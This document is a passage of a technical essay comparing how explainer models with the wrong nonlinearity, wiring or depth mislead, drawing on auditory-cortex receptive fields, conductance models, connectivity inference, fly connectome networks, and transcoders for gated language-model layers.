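| (1, 2) | $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ | 83% |
| (10, 20) | $20x_1 + 10x_2 - 200$ | 99.8% |

With means of (0, 0), the researcher would conclude that the unit ignores both inputs. With means of (1, 2), they would conclude that it responds to both, and twice as strongly to *x*₁. With means of (10, 20), the fit is nearly perfect, even though the unit is still multiplying its inputs. The fits also transfer badly. On inputs with means of (0, 0), the model fitted at (1, 2) has an average squared error of 10, whereas always guessing zero would give an error of 1.

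Using the wrong nonlinearity is not always this misleading. The slope of *y* with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, whose average is *m*₂, so the fitted weight is the average slope. When the inputs are Gaussian, the fitted weights equal the average slopes for any smooth function. In a linear-nonlinear (LN) neuron, the slope is *f*′(*z*)*k*, which always lies along the filter *k*. Unless the slopes average to zero, a linear fit therefore finds the right pattern of weights even though it leaves out the curve *f*, and only the overall scale depends on the stimuli. The slopes of a product point in different directions for different inputs, so the direction of their average depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

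Using uncorrelated inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and give the linear model a third input, *x*₃, that the unit doesn't receive but that equals *x*₁*x*₂. No two of the three inputs are correlated. Yet the best linear fit gives *x*₃ a weight of 1 and the unit's real inputs weights of 0, and it predicts the unit's output perfectly.

### Receptive fields that change with the sound

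Auditory neuroscientists face this problem when they describe a neuron by its spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF), a grid of weights with sound frequency on one axis and time before the response on the other. The predicted response is the weighted sum of recent sound energy across frequencies and times. *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex*, a review, calls the STRF the dominant computational tool for characterising auditory neurons. Researchers often interpret the STRF as showing which sound features the neuron responds to, which assumes that it would be the same if estimated with other sounds.

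Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, tested that assumption on 92 cells in the auditory cortex of ten anaesthetised guinea pigs. They played both recordings of guinea-pig calls and artificial ripples, sounds whose energy rises and falls in drifting waves across frequency and time. They matched the two sets in spectrum, average power and range of modulations. They could estimate a statistically significant receptive field from each set for 42 of the cells.

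They then correlated each cell's two fields, so that identical shapes would score 1 and unrelated ones 0. The average score was 0.15. Noise and any remaining differences between the two sets of sounds would lower the score even for a perfectly linear neuron. Laudanski and colleagues therefore simulated 42 linear neurons with random spikes, matched to the real cells in firing rate and reliability, and analysed them in the same way. The simulated neurons averaged 0.62, so noise and the choice of sounds can account for only part of the disagreement.

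Fields fitted to one kind of sound also predicted responses to the other poorly. Fields fitted to calls predicted responses to new calls with an average correlation of 0.30, but fields fitted to ripples reached only 0.12 on calls. For responses to ripples, the correlation fell from 0.17 with ripple fields to 0.08 with call fields. The neurons' responses to repeats of the same sound were much more consistent. When Laudanski and colleagues split the repeats into two halves, the average responses correlated at about 0.55 for calls and 0.53 for ripples.

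This is good evidence that the neurons are nonlinear, but it doesn't identify the nonlinearity. Laudanski and colleagues tested one candidate, bursting (in which a neuron fires several spikes in quick succession), by removing the bursts, but the two fields became even less alike and the score fell to 0.10.

*Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex*, however, reports very similar STRFs from different artificial sounds, including combinations of ripples, and defends the STRF as a robust linear description of the cell. The two results are compatible, because a field can be stable across similar sounds even if the neuron is far from linear. In the product example, any two sets of independent inputs with the same means give the same weights.

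### Putting the multiplication into the model

If the context of a sound changes how strongly a neuron responds to it, the explainer can include that change. Williamson, Ahrens and colleagues (2016), in *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses*, gave each point of the receptive field a gain that depends on the sound around it:

$$\hat{r}(t) = c + \sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\, s(t-j,\,k) \left( 1 + \sum_{m,n} v_{mn}\, s(t-j-m,\,k+n) \right)$$

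Here *s*(*t*, *k*) is the sound energy at time *t* in frequency channel *k*, and *c* is a baseline rate. The weights *w* form the receptive field, and the weights *v* form a second grid that describes how sound at a nearby time and frequency raises or lowers the gain. With only one input and one neighbour, the formula reduces to *w s*₁(1 + *v s*₂), which contains the product *s*₁*s*₂.

A linear fit to that small version would give *s*₁ a weight of *w*(1 + *vm*), where *m* is the average of *s*₂. If *w* is 1 and *v* is −0.2, the weight is 0.8 when *m* is 1 and 0.2 when *m* is 4. The receptive field seems to shrink in denser sound even though nothing in the neuron has changed. Williamson and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain earlier reports that STRFs adapt to the density of a sound.

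They fitted the model to 64 recordings from the auditory cortex and 101 from the auditory thalamus of anaesthetised mice, which heard random sequences of chords. They compared it with the linear STRF and with two quadratic models, which apply one or two filters to the whole sound and only then pass the result through a curve with squared terms. The table gives the share of the repeatable response that each model predicted, corrected for noise. The lower number in each range comes from new data and the higher from the data used for fitting, so the true value for that type of model should lie between them.

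| Model | Cortex | Thalamus |
|---|---|---|
| Linear STRF | 0.31–0.51 | 0.48–0.68 |
| STRF with local gain | 0.37–0.79 | 0.52–0.83 |
| Quadratic, one filter | 0.34–0.64 | 0.49–0.75 |
| Quadratic, two filters | 0.33–0.98 | 0.51–0.99 |

Williamson and colleagues credit the local gain with improving on the STRF by 41% in the cortex and 16% in the thalamus, taking the midpoints of the ranges. On new data alone, the improvements are modest, at 0.06 and 0.04. The quadratic model with one filter has more than twice as many free parameters as the gain model (720 against 324), yet it fits worse even on the training data. With two filters, it fits the training data almost perfectly but does worse than the gain model on new data. So extra flexibility can't explain the gain model's advantage, which comes from multiplying inputs before adding them up.

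The new form also changed the description of the neurons. In most of them, an earlier sound at a similar frequency lowered the gain, for up to about 160 milliseconds in the cortex and 100 in the thalamus. Nearly simultaneous sound at other frequencies raised it, most strongly about half an octave away. An STRF can show an earlier sound only as exciting or inhibiting the neuron, whereas in the gain model an earlier sound can weaken both excitation and inhibition, so it may increase the response.

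### A conductance model that experimenters could check

The local gain is still a quantity that nobody has measured directly in these neurons. Latimer, Rieke and Pillow (2019), in *Inferring synaptic inputs from spikes with a conductance-based neural encoding model*, chose a nonlinearity whose terms stand for things an electrode can record. Synapses act on a neuron by opening channels in its membrane, and the conductance *g* measures how easily current passes through them. In the conductance-based encoding model, the membrane voltage *V* follows

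$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_l (V - E_l) - g_e (V - E_e) - g_i (V - E_i)$$

$$g_e = \log\left(1 + e^{k_e \cdot x + b_e}\right), \qquad g_i = \log\left(1 + e^{k_i \cdot x + b_i}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for leak, excitation and inhibition. Each *E* is the voltage that the corresponding current pulls the cell towards. The stimulus *x* passes through a separate filter for each kind of synapse, and the logarithm keeps the conductances positive. Another function converts the voltage, adjusted for recent spikes, into a spike rate.

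Because the conductances multiply the voltage, inhibition has an effect that no weighted sum can reproduce. In units where *E*ₗ and *E*ᵢ are 0 and both *E*ₑ and the leak conductance are 1, the voltage settles at *g*ₑ/(1 + *g*ₑ + *g*ᵢ). Inhibition does nothing by itself, since the voltage is 0 whenever *g*ₑ is 0. But if *g*ₑ is 1, raising *g*ᵢ from 0 to 2 lowers the voltage from 0.5 to 0.25.

Latimer and colleagues compared their model with the generalised linear model (GLM), a standard LN-type model that also takes recent spikes into account. They showed that a GLM is equivalent to a conductance model in which inhibition falls by exactly as much as excitation rises. The total conductance then stays constant, so the voltage is a linear function of the stimulus. Anyone who interprets a GLM as this conductance model is therefore making a specific, testable assumption about synapses.

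To test their own model, they fitted it only to the spikes of macaque retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. They then compared the inferred conductances with ones measured in the same cells. In six parasol cells, the correlations were 0.73 for excitation and 0.69 for inhibition. LN models fitted directly to the measured conductances reached 0.89 and 0.82.

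Five midget cells were a harder test, because their excitation and inhibition rise and fall together, contrary to the GLM's assumption. The fitting procedure started from opposite tuning and still found the positive relation. It estimated that inhibition lagged excitation by 8.2 milliseconds, close to the measured 10.1. The correlation between inferred and measured input was 0.85 for excitation but only 0.33 for inhibition. Midget cells receive inhibition both when light increases and when it decreases, and a single filter followed by a single curve can't represent both.

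The model also made a mistake in the parasol cells, putting excitation 12.6 milliseconds ahead of inhibition when the recordings showed no lag. Nobody could have found this error from the spikes alone, which the model predicted well. In nine other cells, it explained 86% of the variance in firing rate, compared with 77% for the GLM. A more biological form doesn't guarantee a correct account, but here it gave the experimenters intermediate quantities to measure, which is the kind of independent check Craver asks for.

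The conductance model also lost less accuracy than the GLM when one set of parameters had to cover several contrasts. Latimer and colleagues presented flickering light at three levels of contrast to eight cells. They fitted each model to all three levels together and compared it with versions fitted to a single level. At the lowest contrast, sharing parameters reduced the GLM's performance by an average of 0.36 bits per spike, a measure of how well a model predicts individual spikes. The conductance model's performance fell by 0.16, although the losses varied widely between cells.

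The two forms are hard to tell apart with some stimuli. For 27 cells stimulated with a grid of independently flickering squares, the conductance model explained 83% of the variance in firing rate and the GLM 79%. In simulations, this stimulus kept excitation and inhibition roughly opposite, as the GLM assumes. The models diverged when the centre and surround of the image had opposite brightness, because excitation and inhibition could then be active together.

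### The two directions of a gated neuron

In a language model with gated MLP layers, researchers already know that the target multiplies. When a gated neuron's gate is strongly open, its activation φ(*g*)*u* is close to *gu*, the product of the outputs of its gate and up filters. One can rewrite that product as a difference of two squares:

$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2}{4}$$

Since *g* = *w*_gate · *x* and *u* = *w*_up · *x*, the first square depends only on how far the input *x* lies along the sum of the two filters, and the second only on how far it lies along their difference. A pure product would also be large when *g* and *u* are both strongly negative, but φ(*g*) is then close to zero, so the gate removes that case. The activation is therefore strongly positive when *g* and *u* are both large and positive, and strongly negative when *g* is large and positive but *u* is large and negative.

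Shabalin and Piotrowski reach the same two cases through the slope of the activation. By the product rule, when the gate is strongly open,

$$\nabla_x a \approx u\, w_{\text{gate}} + g\, w_{\text{up}}$$

If *u* is about equal to *g*, the activation's gradient points along *w*_up + *w*_gate. If *u* is about equal to −*g*, it points along *w*_up − *w*_gate. The activation is negative in the second case, so moving the input along the gradient raises it towards zero, and moving the opposite way makes it more negative. In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, the gate and up filters are nearly at right angles, and so are the two gradient directions. They checked 300 neurons from three layers of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the average gradients at high activation roughly matched the prediction. Positive and negative activations were about equally common, so they treat each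 neuron as two features with opposite outputs.

These directions are averages, though. If *g* is 4 and *u* is 1, the slope is *w*_gate + 4*w*_up. If the two filters are orthogonal and have equal length, this slope points about 31 degrees away from *w*_up + *w*_gate.

A transcoder feature, by contrast, has the same slope whenever it is active. It can copy the direction of one of the neuron's two cases, and many features in the later layers of models lie close to such a direction. A second feature with the opposite output can cover the other case. But a single feature can't copy how the effect of *g* depends on *u*.

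Suppose that on ordinary text *g* and *u* are usually about equal and lie between 2 and 4. The feature

$$\text{ReLU}\left(3(g+u) - 8.5\right)$$

then matches the product closely, with an error of at most 0.5 when *g* and *u* are exactly equal. When both are 3, for example, it gives 9.5 and the product is 9. But the feature depends only on the sum of *g* and *u*, so it also gives 9.5 when *g* is 5 and *u* is 1, where the product is 5. It still gives 9.5 when *g* is 6 and *u* is 0, where the product is 0. The feature has no counterpart to the second square in the formula, which is zero when *g* and *u* are equal and grows as they separate. It also grows too slowly, giving 39.5 when both are 8 and the product is 64.

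Several ReLU features can approximate a curve better than one can, because their sum can follow it with short straight segments. When the segments are equally wide, halving their width cuts the largest error in approximating x² to a quarter. But each ReLU stays active once its input passes the threshold, so a close approximation needs many features active at once, which transcoder training discourages.

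The slopes of real transcoders differ considerably from those of their layers. In one layer of the same Gemma model, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3 between a transcoder and the gated layer it explains. Sparsity contributes to this mismatch along with the missing multiplication, because a sparse explainer has fewer active units with which to build up its slopes. But keeping an equally small number of the layer's own neurons gave alignments 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers, so sparsity isn't the whole cause. Those neurons have both the layer's weights and its nonlinearity, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

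### Adding a linear path to a transcoder

One popular change to the transcoder leaves its features as they are and adds a linear path around them. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, call the result a skip transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 \, \text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The new part is the matrix *W*_skip, which acts on every input in the same way.

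In the product example, a skip path can supply the best linear fit to *x*₁*x*₂, leaving the sparse features to approximate only the remainder, (*x*₁ − *m*₁)(*x*₂ − *m*₂). Paulo and colleagues give a related reason to use a skip path. With 32 active features, an ordinary transcoder's output can respond to small changes in the input along at most 32 independent directions, far fewer than a typical MLP layer allows. The skip path isn't sparse, so it removes this limit.

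Replacing an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an ordinary transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%, while a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. Both transcoders had 32,768 features, 32 of them active. With 64 active features, the loss rose by 1.46% with the ordinary transcoder and 0.59% with the skip transcoder.

The features didn't become harder to interpret. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then measured how accurately a language model could use the explanation to recognise text that activates the feature. With 32 active features, accuracy was 78.7% for ordinary transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) focuses on skip transcoders for these reasons, and notes that the skip connection fixes cases where transcoders reconstruct worse than SAEs.

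These results have limited relevance to gated layers because Pythia's MLP layers have no gates. Paulo and colleagues did train skip transcoders on two models with gated layers, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but for those models they compared them only with SAEs, not with ordinary transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski, working with gated models, added a skip path to a different explainer, made from a layer's most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. Adding the skip path reduced the reconstruction error but did not bring the whole model's predictions closer to the original's.

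The interpretability scores also cover only the sparse features. Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of *W*_skip to future work, so some of the layer's computation is now in a large matrix that nobody has explained. If that matrix acts like the linear fit in the product example, its entries will depend on the training text as well as on the layer. The skip path can improve the predictions, but it doesn't enable the explainer to multiply.

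### What a mismatched explainer can support

An explainer with the wrong nonlinearity can still predict reliably on inputs like those used to fit it. For the product, the error of the linear fit is (*x*₁ − *m*₁)(*x*₂ − *m*₂), so if neither input is more than 0.5 from its mean, the error never exceeds 0.25. Someone who knows the target's equation can work out such a limit in advance. A researcher studying a neuron in the brain, whose equation is unknown, has to rely on tests with new stimuli of the same kind.

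The claim that a neuron has one fixed preferred feature is much harder to defend. In *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity*, Harper, Schoppe and colleagues (2016) fitted small neural networks to 76 neurons in ferret auditory cortex. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable correlation, the networks scored 0.73 on new natural sounds, against 0.67 for LN models and 0.60 for linear ones. Each network started with 20 hidden units, and between one and seven remained important after training. The units covered a wider range of frequencies and times than the LN model's single field, and some neurons responded only when several features occurred together. A single field would hide this requirement, just as the linear fit hides the product. However, the recordings don't show that the hidden units correspond to particular cells.

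A researcher can instead describe what the neuron is sensitive to during a particular sound. Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, did this with recordings from five epilepsy patients who listened to speech. They trained a deep ReLU network for each electrode. For a given moment of sound, they removed the inactive units and multiplied the remaining weights together to get a receptive field for that moment, which equals the network's Jacobian. The networks predicted better than linear models at 87 of 97 electrodes and explained on average 10 percentage points more of the variance. The improvement was larger outside the primary auditory cortex, where the receptive fields also varied more from moment to moment.

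These changing fields are properties of the fitted network, and they describe the brain only if the brain has similar slopes. Keshishian and colleagues trained each network 20 times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and kept only the weights whose sign agreed in at least 19 runs. This guards against chance features of the data, but not against errors that all 20 networks share because they have the same form.

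Anyone with a gated layer's weights can calculate its slopes exactly for each prompt instead of estimating them. For the neuron in the earlier example, on a prompt where *g* is 5 and *u* is 1, a small increase in *u* raises the activation about five times as much as an equal increase in *g*. On a prompt where *g* is 2 and *u* is 4, a small increase in *g* raises the activation about twice as much as an equal increase in *u*. The ReLU feature is active on both prompts and gives *g* and *u* equal weight on each.

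## When the explainer has the wrong wiring or depth

Neuroscientists can record many neurons at once without seeing which of them are connected. To estimate the wiring, they often fit a model in which each neuron's activity depends on the recent activity of the others, and treat the fitted weights as connections. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) tested this practice on simulated circuits whose true wiring was known. Even sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected. The error persisted even with unlimited data from every cell in the circuit.

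### How a false connection arises

Suppose that neuron C drives neurons A and B, which aren't connected to each other. The activity of all three is correlated. A good method should attribute the correlation between A and B to C, and give the connection from B to A a weight of zero. Statisticians call this explaining away. Das and Fiete found that it fails when the model used for inference doesn't match the circuit's true dynamics.

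A small calculation shows why. Let C's activity be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A and B each respond with ReLU(C − 1), so they are silent unless C is at 2, and each adds some independent noise. A researcher who doesn't know about the threshold fits A with a weighted sum of B and C. No straight line in C can follow the threshold, so the fit leaves an error. But B has the same threshold as A, so B's activity contains the very part of A's response that the line misses. The best fit therefore gives B the weight

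$$w_B = \frac{1/18}{1/18 + s^2}$$

where 1/18 is the variance of the part that the line misses and *s*² is the variance of the noise in B. The weight for C is (1 − *w*_B)/2. If A and B are equally noisy, the results are as follows.

| Noise variance | Correlation of A and B | Weight from B (no real connection) | Weight from C (real connection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1/18 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
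| 1/180 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

When A and B are strongly correlated, the false connection looks much stronger than the real one. The fit approaches these weights as the recording gets longer, so more data only makes the researcher more confident in them. A model with the correct threshold would give B a weight of zero in every row.

### The ring network

Das and Fiete used a ring of neurons in which every neuron has the same pattern of connections to its neighbours. A single number, *r*, scales the strength of every connection. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they compared a weak setting that resembles a sensory circuit, a medium one that amplifies its input, and a strong one that resembles a memory circuit. At the strong setting, the network formed patterns of activity across the whole ring, and a wide range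 of inference methods inferred connections between neurons that were not connected.

Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, rebuilt the most strongly coupled version. It has 100 neurons, and the weight between two neurons *d* places apart is

$$W(d) = e^{-d^2/2\sigma_1^2} - a\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma_1 = 6.98,\; \sigma_2 = 7.00,\; a = 1.0005$$

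With these values, *W* is negative at every distance, so the neurons all inhibit one another. The inhibition is strongest between neurons about ten places apart, roughly four times as strong as between immediate neighbours, and has almost vanished by thirty places. All the neurons also receive the same excitatory input, and activity settles into several evenly spaced bumps. Neurons in different bumps can fire together even though they have almost no direct effect on each other.

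Yoon simulated eight minutes of activity and fitted a GLM, the standard model from the retina experiments, to the spikes. In this GLM, a neuron's firing rate is an exponential function of a weighted sum of the other neurons' recent spikes. The simulated neurons instead fired whenever their input crossed a threshold. In a second version they fired at random, at a rate given by a ReLU. The GLM had the wrong nonlinearity in both cases, and it inferred connections between neurons that had little or no connection.

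Yoon's own explainer, a graph neural network, made much smaller errors. It estimates one weight for each pair of neurons, but it learns flexible functions for what one neuron sends to another and how the receiver combines its inputs. The table compares the two explainers. A wiring error of zero is a perfect match, and the prediction score, in bits per spike, measures improvement over a model that assumes a constant firing rate.

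| Simulated network | Explainer | Wiring error | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, several bumps | GLM | 0.244 | 0.695 |
| Threshold, several bumps | Graph network | 0.061 | 0.882 |
| ReLU with random spikes, several bumps | GLM | 0.238 | 0.712 |
| ReLU with random spikes, several bumps | Graph network | 0.049 | 0.876 |
| Threshold, one bump, external input | GLM | 0.125 | 2.534 |
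| Threshold, one bump, external input | Graph network | 0.048 | 2.652 |

The GLM's wiring error fell by about half when Yoon changed the connections so that only one bump could form. This fits Das and Fiete's account, since a single bump leaves fewer unconnected neurons firing together. The graph network probably does better because its flexible functions can account for the nonlinearity, so its weights don't have to. It also benefited from Yoon's assumption that each pair of neurons has equal weights in both directions, which is true of this ring. Yoon doesn't claim that the inferred circuit is the only one that could have produced the spikes.

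Better predictions don't always come with more accurate wiring, so they are not a reliable way to choose between explainers. The better explainer in this table also predicts better, but Yoon reports other results where this pattern fails. When a slowly rotating external input steered the bumps, the GLM's prediction score rose from 0.695 to 0.724, but its wiring error also rose, from 0.244 to 0.259. The graph network's prediction score and wiring error both rose too. In another experiment, Yoon hid some neurons from the graph network and let it include stand-ins for them. Adding more stand-ins kept improving the predictions, but the wiring error levelled off or rose slightly.

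### Recording the circuit in a different state

Since the trouble comes from activity that has settled into a pattern, Das and Fiete suggest recording before it settles. The experimenter briefly suppresses the whole circuit with a simple input and records as the activity recovers. Soon after the suppression, the bumps haven't formed yet, so distant neurons have had little time to become correlated, and the correlations depend more on direct connections. Medical Xpress quotes Das and Fiete as saying that with enough data of this kind, "even a simple correlational inference" could outperform sophisticated algorithms applied to settled activity. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* points out a practical advantage: nobody has to stimulate individually chosen neurons.

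Das and Fiete's *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, an earlier version of the work, also proposes injecting strong noise. The three-neuron example shows why this could help. Extra noise in B makes B a worse substitute for the missing threshold, so raising the noise variance from 1/18 to 1/2 cuts the false weight from 0.50 to 0.10. Both proposals change the circuit's activity during the recording but not the inference model.

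It is sometimes possible to infer connections without knowing the neurons' equations. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, proved this for a broad class of large recurrent networks. Their method uses the timing of correlations between pairs of neurons. A direct connection produces a fast peak in the correlation, while a route through a third neuron produces a slower one, so the fastest part of the correlation isolates the direct connection. In a simulated network of 1,000 spiking neurons, they recorded 200 for 5.6 hours and reconstructed the connections between example pairs. The method recovers an effective connection, which combines the synapse with how strongly the receiving neuron responds.

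However, the proof assumes that the neurons fire asynchronously and that the network has no strong collective patterns. A ring with self-sustaining bumps seems to violate these assumptions, so the two results are compatible. An experimenter would need to know which state a circuit was in before trusting the inferred wiring. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, a later analysis of models that combine neurons' tuning with their connections, also finds that stronger coupling worsens systematic errors, though there the errors come from unobserved influences that change slowly over time.

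### Starting from the true wiring

In the fruit fly, researchers no longer have to infer the wiring from activity. They can slice the brain thinly, image it with an electron microscope and trace the synapses. The resulting wiring diagram, called a connectome, doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong each synapse is. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked whether the wiring and the circuit's task are enough to work out these properties.

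Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from the connectome of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. Each neuron was a single compartment with a leaky voltage, and each synapse passed on a signal only when the sending neuron's voltage exceeded a threshold. They assumed that cells of the same type behave alike and that a connection with twice as many synapses is twice as strong, which left only 734 free parameters. They fitted these by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using recordings of neural activity.

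They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best at the task with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The median prediction of the ten networks was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had established, and the best network was right for 30. The networks also predicted that the cells called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion and that the cells feeding them do not. They made some mistakes, such as reversing the response of one input cell, Tm4.

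Lappalainen and colleagues then removed information from the model. Networks with the full connectome but random values for the other parameters still predicted cells' preference for brightening or darkening well, but not motion detection. Networks trained on the task but given only which cell types connect to which made poor predictions. Those given the connections between individual cells, but not the number of synapses, could predict that a cell would be selective for direction, but not which direction it would prefer.

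This is encouraging for anyone with an imperfect explainer, because the model's neurons are very crude. It has no electrical synapses and none of the chemical signals that change how a whole circuit behaves, yet accurate wiring was enough to predict many properties of individual cells. But most of the comparisons concern what a cell responds to, and they provide less evidence about exactly how its response unfolds over time.

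The 50 networks also differed from one another, although they had identical wiring. The T4c subtype of T4 cell detects upward motion in real flies. The networks fell into three groups with different average errors on the task.

| Preferred direction of T4c | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Up, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The group with the correct preference performed best, but its error was only about 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite preference. The two groups used different mechanisms. In the networks where T4c preferred downward motion, two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. Measuring T4c's preferred direction is therefore enough to choose between the two mechanisms. The networks with the correct preference in T4c also have the preferences that experimenters have found in Mi4 and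 Mi9.

Sparse wiring may have made the problem easier. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave a second network the first one's wiring but not its connection strengths, then trained it on the same task. Matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When the second network also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

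### What a connectome leaves undetermined

A connectome can be compatible with very different behaviour even in a circuit of one neuron. Suppose the neuron excites itself through a connection of strength 1, and that its gain *g* says how strongly it responds to input:

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + g x + u$$

Here *x* is the neuron's activity, *u* is the input from outside and τ is the neuron's own time constant, say 10 milliseconds. With a steady input, the activity settles at *u*/(1 − *g*) and approaches that level with a time constant of τ/(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5, the neuron doubles its input and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If *g* is 0.9, it multiplies its input by ten and has a time constant of 100 milliseconds. If *g* is exactly 1, it holds its activity indefinitely after the input ends, which makes it a simple memory. All three neurons have the same wiring diagram. The ring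 in Das and Fiete's work changes from a sensory circuit to a memory circuit in a similar way when *r* increases.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of which solutions remain possible in larger networks. In their set-up, a "student" network learns to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that stands for the brain. The two networks have the same connections but different values for the properties of their neurons and synapses. The connectome often didn't constrain the dynamics enough, even for networks that perform a specific task. Beiran's talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes the same set-up, and according to its summary on the seminar site World Wide, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

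In the one-neuron example, measuring how far the activity rises for one known input would determine *g*. A few recordings can similarly constrain the parameters of a large circuit because every recorded neuron also depends on many unrecorded ones. But knowing the wiring is important, because without a connectome, a student network trained on part of a simulated teacher can learn a different mechanism, even when both networks have the same kind of equation.

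Knowing some general facts about the wiring can also help. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted networks to recordings, then tested them on experiments that used light to switch particular neurons on or off. Standard recurrent networks predicted these new conditions poorly. Some biological assumptions, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons with structured connections, improved the predictions in a simulation and in mice.

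### A two-step computation that looks like one step

Researchers who study a language model already know every connection in it and how strong each one is. Their explanation can still get the wiring wrong if they replace parts of the model with an explainer that is wired differently. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is the main example, because its features can write directly to later layers. A group of interpretability researchers tested the effect of these direct connections in a network small enough to build by hand.

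Their network takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each +1 or −1, and computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

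The second has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1. If *a* and *b* are equal, *e* and *f* are both 0. The neurons *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The sum *e* + *f* + *g* + *h* therefore counts how many of the two XORs are true, and *i* is 1 only when both are. Each of the nine quantities has its own place in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

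The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with about two features active at a time. Only eight features ever became active, all in the first layer. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers directly. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding outputs. The CLT had turned the computation into a lookup table, and a circuit traced through it would show *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* producing *i* in a single step.

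An intervention shows that this circuit is wrong. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the network computes *e* = 1, *g* = 1 and *i* = 1. Setting *e* to 0 before the second layer runs reduces *i* to 0. The CLT's active features don't depend on *e*, so the CLT still predicts *i* = 1. The researchers found that blocking the connection between the two layers also breaks the original network, although none of the CLT's active features depend on that connection.

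Ordinary transcoders, one trained for each layer, also reproduced the outputs perfectly. The second had non-zero encoder weights only for *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and became active only when the expression was true, so it matched the network's real second step. Its form didn't guarantee this, because the residual stream still contains *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* at the second layer, and a transcoder there could have learned the same kind of lookup table. But it did have to use a second-layer feature whenever *i* was 1, whereas the CLT could leave that layer empty.

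### Why extra decoders cost so little

The CLT skipped a step because its training made this cheap. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, and that this experiment followed, charges each feature

$$\lambda \tanh(c \cdot \lVert W \rVert \cdot a)$$

In this formula, *a* is the feature's activation, λ and *c* are constants, and *W* is the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The joined vector has length √9 = 3, whereas if nine features each wrote one of these vectors, the lengths of their decoder vectors would add up to 9.

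The tanh function makes the discount larger because it levels off at 1. If the quantity inside it is 3 for a feature that writes to one layer, the penalty is 0.995λ. Adding an equally long decoder for a second layer raises the quantity to about 4.24 and the penalty to 0.9996λ. Using a second feature instead would add another 0.995λ. For CLTs that keep the *k* largest activations, extra decoders add no penalty. Sparsity here removes a layer's features altogether, though it can also give an explainer false features within a single layer.

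A CLT is meant to use one feature for a signal that many layers strengthen. But such a signal can look the same in a CLT as a shortcut past several real steps. The feature is a shortcut if a later layer depends on something new that an earlier layer computed, and blocking that intermediate result should then change the outcome.

The researchers suggested several repairs. They thought the most promising was to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer, so that nine decoders would count as 9. One reader of their work had already tried something like this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and seen little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may be the reason. In the example above, the new rule would raise its input from 4.24 to 6, but the penalty was already almost at its maximum. The reader suggested a separate penalty on decoder length.

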